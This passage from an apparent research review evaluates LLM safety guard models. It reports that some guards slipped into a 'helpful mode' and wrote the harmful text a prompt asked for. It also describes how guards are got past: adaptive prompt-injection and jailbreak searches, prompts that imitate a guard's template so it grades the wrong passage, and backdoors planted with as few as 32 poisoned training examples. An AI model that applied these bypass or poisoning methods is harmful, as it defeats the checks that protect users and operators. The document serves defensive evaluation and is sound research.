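The new prompts also differ from the public ones in ways unrelated to memorization. Some of the examples Young prints are not clearly harmful. In one, a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family, and another asks how a company would detect tampering with its machinery. A guard whose policy covers violence, weapons and crime would be right to pass the refund request. Young reports that annotators agreed very closely on the new labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but annotators can agree that a customer-service bot should refuse something that a safety guard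 has no reason to flag. On the 28 prompts with a business pretext, the guards were marked wrong 97% of the time on average. The labels probably conflicted with the guards' policies on some of these.

Young also ran five guards with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, which is hard to reconcile with memorisation of surface patterns. He takes this as a sign that it had learned general safety concepts, though elsewhere in the paper he treats its drop on new prompts as a sign of overfitting. Both could be true, since a guard might have learned concepts that cover blunt requests but not disguised ones. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, so the choice of template can matter more than the choice between two guards.

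Testers could tell these explanations apart by writing new prompts that match the public ones in bluntness and topic. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of these, memorisation would be an unlikely cause and the pretexts would be the problem. If it caught many fewer, memorisation would be the likelier cause. Bassani and Sanchez came close to this test when they reworded a role-play template, and the guards that had resisted the original did much worse on the reworded version.

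### Guards that answered the prompt

Two of the ten guards sometimes replied to a prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Young calls this "helpful mode" and counted it in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. In some cases the guard wrote the harmful text the prompt had asked for. He found helpful-mode responses with an automatic check for long, conversational answers and confirmed a sample by hand. He attributes this behaviour to safety training not fully replacing the guards' original training as general assistants.

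The failure would turn a defensive tool into an attack vector, as Young describes it, only if an operator showed the guard's output to users, which few would have reason to do. The more common risk is that the operator's software can't find a verdict in the guard's answer and has to assign one anyway. By Young's count, Granite Guardian 3.2 labelled 12.5% of harmful prompts safe and caught only about half. The rest, more than a third, apparently produced no readable verdict, and his accuracy figures treat these as errors. An operator who blocked every unreadable case would stop far more harmful prompts than the accuracy figure suggests, but would also block more harmless ones. Operators who read the score from the logits of the two possible answers always get a number, though it may mean little if the model was about to write something other than a verdict.

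### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Young's prompts were new, but he didn't revise them to get past particular guards. Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks to the twelve defences they tested. Those defences fall into four groups: instructions added to the model's prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters that screen text, and methods that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. For each defence, the team chose whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work. These methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and human contestants.

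The team measured attack success differently depending on the defence. Eight of the twelve defences protect AI agents from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent reads. The team tested these on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark and counted an attack as successful when the agent carried out the hidden instruction. For defences against jailbreaks, they used harmful requests from HarmBench. They checked the successful attacks by hand, and they warn against comparing success rates across defences tested on different benchmarks.

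MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr's team reached a success rate of 96%. The table gives the team's results for the four filters, each protecting an agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
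|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack and then failed in 71% of scenarios. PromptGuard and Model Armor did not show the same dramatic drop from near-perfect protection, because they barely reduced the static attack's success rate, which was only 30% with no filter. PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half, and a filter loosened enough for practical use would probably stop fewer attacks.

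Three of these filters are small classifiers trained to spot injected instructions, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. None is a guard model like Llama Guard. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, which a filter can't flag without also flagging real ones. A request for weapon instructions is harder to make look routine, so the exact percentages may not carry over to guard models. The closest evidence for guard models is the staged attack by McKenzie's team, which succeeded on 71% of requests.

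### Whether those attackers are realistic

One objection is that few real attackers have this much access or patience, and most people who send harmful prompts to a chatbot probably copy something they found online. The automated search had access to each filter's confidence score and verdict, used a capable language model to propose new wording, and could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. In the human contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the team counted a defence as beaten if any one of them succeeded.

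The attacks needed little effort once someone had built the tools. Among searches that succeeded, the median number of queries against a filter was between 21 and 46, as the table above shows. The contestants beat every defence they faced with much less information than the search had. They never saw a filter's score and did not know whether a defence was in place. Access to scores is realistic for an open guard anyway.

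The contest is weaker evidence about individual attackers. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, the humans together succeeded on every one and the search on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29; the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An operator who faces one moderately skilled attacker is safer than the 100% success rate implies.

A static score gives operators a useful estimate of how often a guard stops people who reuse published attacks, but it is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence of robustness. For instance, *YuFeng-XGuard* describes its wide set of public benchmarks as a way to ensure "comprehensive and unbiased results", but those benchmarks contain no attacks that adapt to the guard.

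### What a sound evaluation reports

Testers should set every guard to the same false positive rate before comparing how many attacks each one catches. Fomin tried four prompts for a language model judge, which detected between 11% and 93% of injected instructions depending on the prompt. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. A dedicated detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. These two would rank as the best options in his study on detection alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that set every detector to the same low false positive rate, removed duplicates across datasets, and tested on datasets absent from training.

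The harmless texts in a test have to resemble the ones the guard will meet. Oblakov's team set aside one Russian test set before development and scored the finished guard on it once. The guard flagged 56% of the safe replies in that set, compared with 4% and 19% on the two response sets used during development. All the replies in the reserved set answered attack prompts, many in character for a role-play, and only 71 were safe. Still, an operator relying on the development figures would have expected far fewer false alarms. The developers' choice of tests also affected the ranking, since HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third of 35 guards when three test sets written by its developers were included and fifth without them.

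Attack success rates can also mislead when they are calculated over different sets of attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences with low attack success rates under static attack that rose to as much as 50% under adaptive attack. But the static rate covers 420 cases, while the adaptive rate covers 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Twenty successes are 50% of 40 but could be as little as 5% of 420, if no attack would have worked on the rest. In the contest run by Nasr's team, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when PromptGuard protected it, compared with 9.3% without PromptGuard. Contestants earned more for shorter prompts, so many kept submitting after their first success, and the higher rate does not mean that the filter helped attackers.

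Counts and intervals let readers judge results from small samples. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, which Meta did not build to detect injections, flagged 0 of 133 texts containing injected instructions, with an upper limit of 2.3% on the true rate. The guard also flagged 0 of 110 harmless texts, a result that would look excellent if reported without the first.

Evaluators should also state what the attacker could see and how many attempts they had. *AgentRedBench* separates persistence from adaptation with three conditions: one attempt, the same attack repeated three times, and three attempts in which the attacker revises the attack. Without the middle condition, a tester might credit adaptation with successes that came from trying again. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes human effort well. Its 127 hired remote workers attacked versions of GPT-5 Mini for a bounty of usually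 $510 per combination of system and task. They succeeded 36.2% of the time on the original model, 11.7% after further training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the output. Alotaibi and Ahmed usefully name the one defence that they could not attack adaptively within their budget, instead of listing it as robust.

New prompts reduce the risk of memorisation, but they won't represent real use if testers simply make them up. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) builds test sets for six new kinds of attack from a live service's traffic. None of the guards it compares had seen these test sets, but the paper's own guard had trained on other examples of the same attacks, so the comparison favours that guard.

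Results by category matter because an average depends on the mix of prompts. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, 28.9% of jailbreaks, 27.4% of instructions hidden in documents and 15.2% of attempts to extract secret information, while flagging 3.0% of harmless texts. It would catch about 91% of the prompts in a test set with nine plainly harmful requests for every jailbreak, but only about 36% if the proportions were reversed.

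Evaluators could follow all of these rules and still make one mistake. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guard's measured benefit can depend on the text evaluators give it. With the same attack, prompts, guard and judge, the guard gave a statistically significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on what filled one slot in its input. A stronger attack would not reveal this mistake, so evaluators also need to publish the exact text each guard received.

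### Whether static scores predict adaptive results

Nasr's team tested seven defences and an undefended agent on each of four underlying models, which allows a rough check of whether defences that do well against static attacks also do better against adaptive ones. The rank correlation between static and adaptive attack success, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.8 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 with Llama 3.3 and 0.3 with MetaSecAlign. A value of 1 means both types of attack rank the defences in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation can't be calculated for GPT-5 Mini because every static attack failed, although adaptive success ranged from 47% to 81%.

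Eight systems per model are too few for firm conclusions, and only four of the defences are filters. The figures suggest that a static test may help to rank defences if its attacks still work on some of them. It gives a poor idea of the actual risk, and it cannot rank defences that all score near zero.

Settling whether published robustness scores for guard models can be trusted would take a test of about 20 open guards, each set to flag 1% of the same harmless prompts. Testers would measure each guard's miss rate on public harmful prompts, new ones in the same style and new ones in a different style. They would then attack every guard with the same adaptive methods and record the bypass rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. Repeating each attack several times would show how much of the difference between guards is due to chance.

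The most useful result would be the correlation between static scores and adaptive results at each query budget. If static scores ranked the guards well at 10 queries but badly at 1,000, operators worried about casual misuse could keep using them, but operators facing determined attackers would need adaptive tests. If the new prompts predicted adaptive results much better than the public ones, developers could get most of the benefit of adaptive testing by regularly replacing their test sets, which takes far less work than attacking every guard. If neither set of prompts predicted adaptive results, operators could not use published static scores to judge which guard better resists attack.

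## Whether training on attacks makes guard models robust

A guard model trained on attacks that fooled it usually resists those attacks and similar ones. So far, this training has not stopped attackers who can see the trained guard's scores and search it for new weaknesses. The training can also make a guard flag more harmless text, unless developers disguise harmless training examples as well as harmful ones.

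### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a guard's weights to reduce its average error on labelled texts. Adversarial training tries to reduce its error on the worst version of each text that an attacker could produce. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $s_\theta(x)$ for the score the guard gives a text $x$, $y$ for the text's true label, and $A(x)$ for the altered versions of $x$ that keep that label. The loss $L$ measures how far a score lies from the true label. Developers look for the weights that achieve

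$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(s_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker chooses the input that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses the model weights $\theta$ that minimize that maximum. The usual loss for a harmful text $x$ with score $s_\theta(x)$ is $-\ln s_\theta(x)$. A prompt that scores 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and a rewrite of it that scores 0.38 has a loss of 0.97, so training on both mostly raises the score of the rewrite.

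Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text, because there are too many possible rewrites and each one needs a check that its meaning has survived. The cheapest substitute is a fixed set of known attacks, $F(x)$, which the developer collects before training. Every attack in $F(x)$ also belongs to $A(x)$, so

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)} L\big(s_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(s_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

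A guard model trained on a fixed list of attacks can learn to handle all of them while the worst attack outside the list does as much damage as before. The list also goes out of date during training, because changing the model's weights changes which attacks work.

A developer can instead run an attack program against the guard during training, add whatever gets through to the training data, and repeat. This keeps the attacks current, but the guard trains only on the kinds of attack the program can generate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe a similar limit in chat models. The harmful behaviour that simulated attacks produce tends to be too uniform to represent real jailbreaks. They changed the search to favour variety and report better resistance.

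### WildGuard's fixed collection

WildGuard is the best-known open guard from the period when developers relied on fixed collections of training data. The 2024 paper *WildGuard* lists 86,759 training items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. The items come from synthetic data, real conversations and existing annotator-written sets. Both the plain and the adversarial prompts include harmless as well as harmful examples. Without the harmless adversarial prompts, a guard could learn to treat any elaborate framing as a sign of harm.

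Developers who train on a varied collection of attacks hope that the training will generalise to unseen ones. Nasr and colleagues identify this as the premise of three of the twelve defences they attacked: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, all for chat models or agents. Although the training attacks for these defences came from a mix of hand-written rules and automated optimisation, MetaSecAlign still failed in nearly every scenario under adaptive attack.

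WildGuard's later results also count against the idea that training on attacks makes guard models robust. It caught fewer than half of Young's newly written harmful prompts, and a published rewriting attack got every ClearHarm request past a pipeline that used WildGuard to screen both prompts and responses. However, nobody has trained a version of WildGuard without the adversarial prompts and run the same tests on it, so that training may have helped more than these failures suggest.

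### Searching for attacks during training

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the search for attacks inside the training loop. Its guard, DARWIN-Guard, starts from Qwen3Guard 8B and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, an automated attacker rewrites training prompts up to 20 times each, stopping when the current guard mislabels a rewrite. If no attempt works, the last rewrite goes into the training data anyway, so the method only approximates the inner maximum. Another language model discards rewrites that change the original's meaning. The guard then trains on the remaining rewrites and their originals.

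The attacker also expands its set of rewriting strategies from 50 to 200, adding new ones only if they work on a separate chat model. Some strategies come from public sources, which could let outsiders plant material in the training data.

The attacker disguises harmless prompts too, trying to make the guard flag them. Of the 500 examples in each round, 450 are harmless, half of them disguised and half plain. A guard that treated disguise as a sign of harm would therefore be wrong on most of the disguised examples.

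The table gives the average share of harmful prompts each version caught on nine public test sets.

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B as released | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| New attacks each round, strategies that grow without feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
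| Full method | 95.0% |

Training on a fixed set produced about half of the total gain, and searching during training produced the other half. The differences between the middle rows are small, and the published settings list only one random seed, so some of them could be due to chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard. Qi and colleagues gave it a template without its usual "controversial" label, and about 4 of the 10 points between the two models come from a single test set, on which Qwen3Guard caught 52% and DARWIN-Guard caught 90%.

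These nine test sets are static. Qi's team also built a fixed set of test prompts from families of attack that it had kept out of the whole process. The guard cleared 54% of these prompts at an early stage of training and 26% at the end. When trained on a fixed pool of 50 strategies, it still cleared 49%. Searching for new attacks during training thus helped the guard catch kinds of attack it had never seen, although about a quarter of the prompts still got past it. The test prompts were not adapted to the guard, so an attacker who revised them would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

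Qi and colleagues also tested their attacker on four of the defenders released by two earlier projects, MAGIC and LSA, which had likewise trained an attacker and a defender against each other. Those defenders were chat models, and the attacker succeeded against them 92% to 100% of the time with at most 60 queries per request. Each defender had learned to resist the attacker it trained with, but not a different one. DARWIN-Guard has not yet been tested against an equally strong attacker from outside its own project, and the project's own attacker kept finding new weaknesses. The attacker's 150-strategy version succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage.

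### Reasoning about intent before the verdict

In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a guard model to recognize disguised prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini write a few sentences about each of 1,000 labelled prompts, 773 of them harmful, saying whether the prompt used a trick such as role-play and what the person really wanted. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B to write this kind of analysis before giving its verdict. The training changed 0.5% of the parameters and took about an hour on one GPU.

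On the disguised prompts in WildGuard's test set, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 51% to 92%. On 282 published jailbreak prompts, the miss rate fell from 10.3% to 1.8%. Lin's team credits part of the gain to the written reasoning, and also trained a second version on the same examples with only the labels. The table compares the versions on the disguised prompts. Its second column is calculated from the published recall and precision, which imply 341 harmful and 455 harmless prompts.

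| Guard | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged (implied) | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B as released | 51% | 7% | 44 points |
| Fine-tuned on labels alone | 85% | 17% | 68 points |
| Fine-tuned on labels and reasoning | 92% | 28% | 64 points |

(The text of the paper gives error counts for the original guard that do not quite match its own tables. The calculation uses the tables.)

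Fine-tuning on labels produced most of the improvement. Adding reasoning to the training caught about 26 more harmful prompts but also flagged about 51 more harmless ones. The version trained with reasoning was slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as measured by Zhang and colleagues' harm gap. Prompting the original guard to reason, with no training, didn't help.

Lin and colleagues point out that the reasoning made the guard stricter on disguised prompts and more lenient on plain ones, which a change of threshold alone would not do. They conclude that the guard learned to recognise adversarial framing. That seems right, but the guard also seems to have learned to treat that framing as a sign of harm. One of its new false alarms was a prompt that asked an "editor" to review a controversial academic article. DARWIN-Guard's disguised harmless prompts are meant to prevent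 this association, which the guard may have learned because only 227 of its training examples were harmless.

Both the training set and the main test set draw on WildGuard's data, and all the attacks were static. Lin's team ran the training once. The result therefore shows that a little fine-tuning can fix how a guard handles familiar attacks, but it provides limited evidence about attackers who adapt to the fine-tuned guard.

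### A guard that grades the wrong passage

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Utkarsh Kanwat, an independent researcher, tested a repair for a weakness in guard prompts against both static and adaptive attacks. Many prompt templates mark the policy and the text under review with ordinary words, which an attacker can also use in the text. If part of a submission resembles the guard's own prompt, the guard may grade a harmless passage supplied by the attacker instead of the harmful request, which then reaches the protected model unaltered.

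In one test, this attack got all 75 harmful requests that Mistral's Shieldstral had flagged past the guard. An instruction to disregard the request got none through. When the attacker's own passage was harmful, the guard kept flagging the text. Both results are consistent with the guard grading the wrong passage rather than being persuaded to be lenient. For each of the five guard families in Kanwat's benchmark, some version of the attack worked on at least 93% of the texts the guard had flagged, though he chose the best version for each guard after seeing the results.

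The repair uses a frozen copy of the original guard as a teacher. Kanwat generated the training attacks himself, so he knew where each part of a text began and ended. The teacher scores every part separately and the whole text together, and the guard in training learns to give the whole text the highest of these scores. If $x$ is the whole text, $P(x)$ the set of its parts and $s_0$ the frozen guard's score, the training target $t(x)$ is

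$$t(x)=\max_{p\,\in\,P(x)\cup\{x\}} s_0(p).$$

Suppose the harmful request scores 0.98 alone and the attacker's passage scores 0.01, but the guard gives the combination only 0.03. The target is 0.98, so training pushes the guard's score for the combination up. For a harmless request with the same passage added, all three scores are low and so is the target. The guard therefore can't do well by flagging every text that resembles its prompt.

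Taking the maximum also means that the teacher doesn't need to identify which part is the attack. Kanwat tried a simpler target, the score of the original text alone. The guard trained on it resisted the attack about as well, but when he put the harm in the added part instead, it flagged less than 1% of the texts, while the guard trained on the full target flagged at least 95%. The guard with the simpler target had learned to ignore whatever came after the imitation, so attackers could have hidden harmful text there.

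The training set contains 5,000 texts, each included once unmodified and twice with an attack applied. It also contains 1,250 harmless texts, such as forms and chat logs, whose structure resembles a prompt. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Why the repair both works and fails

Kanwat tested the repaired guard on forms of the attack, harmless passages and imitated questions that were absent from its training data, and then against attackers who adapt to it. The table includes only texts that the guard flagged when unaltered. The last three columns count texts for which at least one attempt worked.

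| Shieldstral | Attacks cleared, held-out forms | Texts cleared, 684 listed variants tried | Texts cleared, search guided by scores | Texts cleared, same search with plain harmless text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 75.0% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Repaired | 0.8–1.6% | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Repaired, with protected boundaries | 0.9% | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | not run |

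Repeated attempts alone don't explain the gap between the 1% and the 47 of 50. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with the search's limit of 300 attempts would succeed $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of the time. But the attempts are far from independent, since trying 684 variants from Kanwat's list on each text got only 4 of the 50 past the guard model. Within the range of attacks that training covered, the repair therefore holds up well even against a persistent attacker.

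The search succeeded because it left that range. In the held-out tests, the imitation always came after the harmful request, and it came before the request in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. It came first in 34 of the search's 47 successes. The list of 684 also included this position, so position alone can't explain the successes. The search also had a larger supply of harmless text, 500 ordinary user prompts, and every successful attempt used one. Kanwat did not separate the effect of position from that of the new text.

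About half of the remaining weakness did not depend on imitation. For 26 of the 47 texts, the same search could also get past the guard by adding harmless prompts that did not resemble its template. The repair had reduced that number only from 35.

In min-max terms, training lowered the loss on attacks that one program could generate, and the search then maximised the loss over a wider set. A held-out test measures how well a repair generalises within the first set. Kanwat did not retrain the guard on the successful attacks that the search found, so it is unclear whether a second round would have closed these gaps or moved the weakness elsewhere.

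The search needs the guard's scores, which anyone can compute for an open guard. A method that also used the weights to compute gradients got all 20 texts that Kanwat tried past the repaired guard. If a service hid the scores, an attacker would need a slower search like the one Davies and colleagues ran against private classifiers.

The repair also does not help the guard catch harmful texts that it misses without an attack. Shieldstral caught 47% of the harmful texts in Kanwat's clean test sample before the repair and about the same share after it, because the teacher was the original guard. Conventional adversarial training, which uses the true labels as targets, raised that share to about 84%. The guard trained this way resisted the attacks as well as the repaired one in a simpler version of the test, but it wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of harmless texts instead of 5%, and it missed more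 than 90% of the texts whose harmful content was in the added part.

### Marking where the user's text begins

Separating the policy more clearly from the text under review did not remove the problem without training in Kanwat's test, which wrapped the user's text in special tokens that no user can type. On their own, the tokens made no difference, and the guard cleared 76.8% of the attacks, because the model had never learned what the tokens meant. Combined with the repair, they reduced the search's successes from 47 texts to 34. This was their only clear benefit, and it comes from one training run of each version.

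OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard already has a boundary of this kind. The operator's policy goes in a system message and the text under review in a user message, and OpenAI trained the model to give system messages priority. In one test from *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the user message is written to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 0.512, where 1 is best, and the 120-billion version scored 0.728. The general models they were trained from scored 0.639 and 0.780, so the guard training apparently weakened this protection. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why.

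The test treats the guard as a chatbot that has to follow its instructions, so 0.512 is not a bypass rate. Getting the model to say a forbidden phrase means making it obey the wrong instruction, whereas the attack in Kanwat's study contains no instruction. Kanwat found that a version written for gpt-oss-safeguard's own format made the 20-billion-parameter model clear 72% of the texts it had previously flagged, despite the boundary between system and user messages. Both results are reasons to doubt that the boundary is secure, but neither can be used to predict the other.

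### What a private system does differently

Anthropic runs a slower version of the same loop, with people in place of the attack program. It pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, and after a successful attack it may redesign the system as well as retrain it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four designs, which cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

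| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe on the protected model first, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

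The final design has the best record, since no jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. But the evidence that it is more robust than the previous design is weak. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and finding one or none would happen by chance almost half the time. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Davies and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers in November 2025, before Anthropic began trying the final design on real traffic, so their target was probably an earlier system.

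Operators of open guards can copy much of Anthropic's architecture. Many open response guards already read the prompt along with the response. Operators can also run a small guard on everything and a larger one only on what the small one flags, for instance with two sizes of Qwen3Guard. Anthropic's small classifier costs a third as much to run as its large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the pair costs $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times as much as running the large one on everything.

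The probe is harder to copy because it requires access to the protected model's internal activity. An operator who runs an open chat model has that access, but one who pays for a closed model through an online service does not. The probe is a simple linear classifier that reads this activity, so it adds almost no computation. Probes may be worth the extra work, since Anthropic found that the errors of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers. Averaging the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. An attacker trying to defeat both would have to fool the guard, change what the protected model represents internally, and still get a useful answer.

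Any operator can also adopt a narrow policy. Anthropic's classifiers presumably refuse so little traffic partly because few people ask about nerve agents. A general guard that also covers insults, fraud and medical advice has many more chances to be wrong. An operator who mainly fears one kind of misuse could fine-tune an open guard to detect only that, using harmless questions from the same field as counterexamples.

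An open guard model can't rely on secrecy. Its publisher could and should pay for the same testing before releasing the weights, but afterwards anyone can keep searching for attacks in private.

### The effect on harmless text

Training on attacks can raise false alarms, as Oblakov's team found after adding data in rounds. DARWIN-Guard gives the clearest measurement of how much harmless training examples matter. When disguised harmless prompts were left out of training, the share of everyday common-sense questions the guard let through fell from 98.8% to 81.5%. When all harmless prompts were left out, it fell to 58.2%. Both changes increased the share of harmful prompts caught, so ranking the versions by that figure alone would put the least usable one first.

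The usual test of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school exam. Recent guards do well on it. DARWIN-Guard flags 2.4% of these prompts, and the repaired Shieldstral flags 3% to 5%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4% for a reasoning guard trained on WildGuard's data.

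Guard models can flag far more harmless prompts on harder test sets. DARWIN-Guard flags 20% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which are similar in subject to its harmful ones. Shieldstral flags about half of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, with or without the repair. In Kanwat's study, the conventionally trained version flagged fewer than 1% of those prompts, but did worse than the repaired guard on XSTest and on ordinary harmless text. Which of the two methods looks better therefore depends on the test set.

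Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench contains disguised harmless text, the kind of input on which adversarial training is most likely to cause false alarms. In Lin's results, it raised false alarms on such prompts from 7% to 28%. Kanwat checked for the same effect on harmless texts that happened to resemble the guard's prompt. The repair raised false alarms only from 0.2% to 0.7% on Shieldstral, but from 2.4% to 22.5% on Llama Guard 3 1B and from 10.5% to 25.9% on Qwen3Guard 0.6B. He does not know why the guards differ. A developer who tuned the method on one guard and applied it to others without checking would have missed this difference.

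### What would show lasting gains

A convincing test would run for several rounds, with separate teams attacking and training the guard. Testers could start with one open guard and, after each round, train a new version on the attacks that beat the last one. They would reset the threshold each time so that every version flagged 1% of the same harmless texts, half of them disguised. A control guard would get the same amount of further training on plain labelled text, because Lin's experiment showed how much ordinary fine-tuning can do alone.

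After each round, new attackers who have the weights but took no part in the training would try to get 300 flagged texts past the guard. Testers would mainly measure how many queries per text the attackers need to succeed on half of them. For the repaired Shieldstral, that number is below 300, which takes under three seconds of computing at 100 short prompts a second, compared with 17 minutes for the repair. Testers would also replay the attacks from earlier rounds to check that the guard still resists them, and would repeat the whole process with several random seeds.

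If the number rose from 300 to 3,000 and then to 30,000, even for attackers who used methods absent from training, adversarial training would be making the models more robust, and operators would have a strong reason to install each new version. If it returned to a few hundred after every round, training would only be moving the weakness. Each version might still stop the attacks already in circulation, but its protection would last only until someone searched the new weights, so its value would depend on how quickly publishers released repairs and operators installed them.

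## Whether a guard model's own training can be trusted

The attacks described so far change the text that a guard reads. In a poisoning attack, someone changes the guard itself, usually by getting chosen examples into its training data. The most serious version plants a backdoor, so that the guard works normally except when a text contains a trigger that only the attacker knows, which makes it label harmful text safe. The trigger is a universal perturbation that the attacker plants during training instead of having to search for one afterward.

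Researchers have planted backdoors in guard models with as few as 32 training examples. Ordinary tests won't reveal such a backdoor, and people hired to attack the guard will probably miss it too, since they don't know what to look for. The researchers did this in their own laboratories, and none of their studies reports a poisoned guard in public use.

### Where outside material gets in

Developers build open guards from material that many other people produced. An attacker could tamper with it at five points:

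- The base model. The risk here is inferred from other models. The backdoor that took only 250 malicious documents worked on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, Anthropic reports, a range that includes most open guards. But the backdoor only made the models write nonsense, and The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* notes that it is unclear whether the method could defeat safety mechanisms.
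- Public safety datasets. Two studies, described below, put mislabelled examples into a guard's training data. One poisoned public dataset could affect several guards, since developers have reused WildGuard's data repeatedly. Developers also often collect such data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out.
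- Synthetic data. Researchers have poisoned a guard through training examples that another language model wrote for it. For synthetic data more generally, the evidence comes from other models. In one such attack, draganover, Dur and colleagues, in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, used harmless-looking text to change a model's attitude to a chosen subject, and the effect carried across model families.
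- An operator's own fine-tuning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a language model that misclassified security alerts after someone poisoned its fine-tuning data. That is close to a guard's job, but the model was not a guard.
- Re-uploaded copies. Anyone can download a guard, alter it and publish the result under a similar name. The nearest experiment concerns models that grade the quality of other models' answers.

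Fine-tuning can also damage a guard when nobody has tampered with the data. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions, Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. But the test used only 20 prompts and looked for refusal keywords, although a guard is supposed to output a label. Granite Guardian's answers after fine-tuning were neither refusals nor harmful help, so it may have stopped working as a classifier. An operator would notice that quickly, unlike a backdoor, which is designed to stay hidden.

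### How few examples a backdoor needs

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The share of toxic prompts it labelled safe rose 38 points, from 45% to 83% (the abstract gives 89%), while its accuracy on clean text stayed at 92.7%. An attacker would struggle to supply a tenth of a large dataset, which for WildGuard's would be about 8,700 items.

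Poisoning a very small share of a classifier's training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to detect requests for help with biological harm. They added harmful examples that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless". With 32 such examples, the classifier missed nearly 100% of harmful requests containing the trigger, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. In the largest set, 32 examples are about 0.1% of the data.

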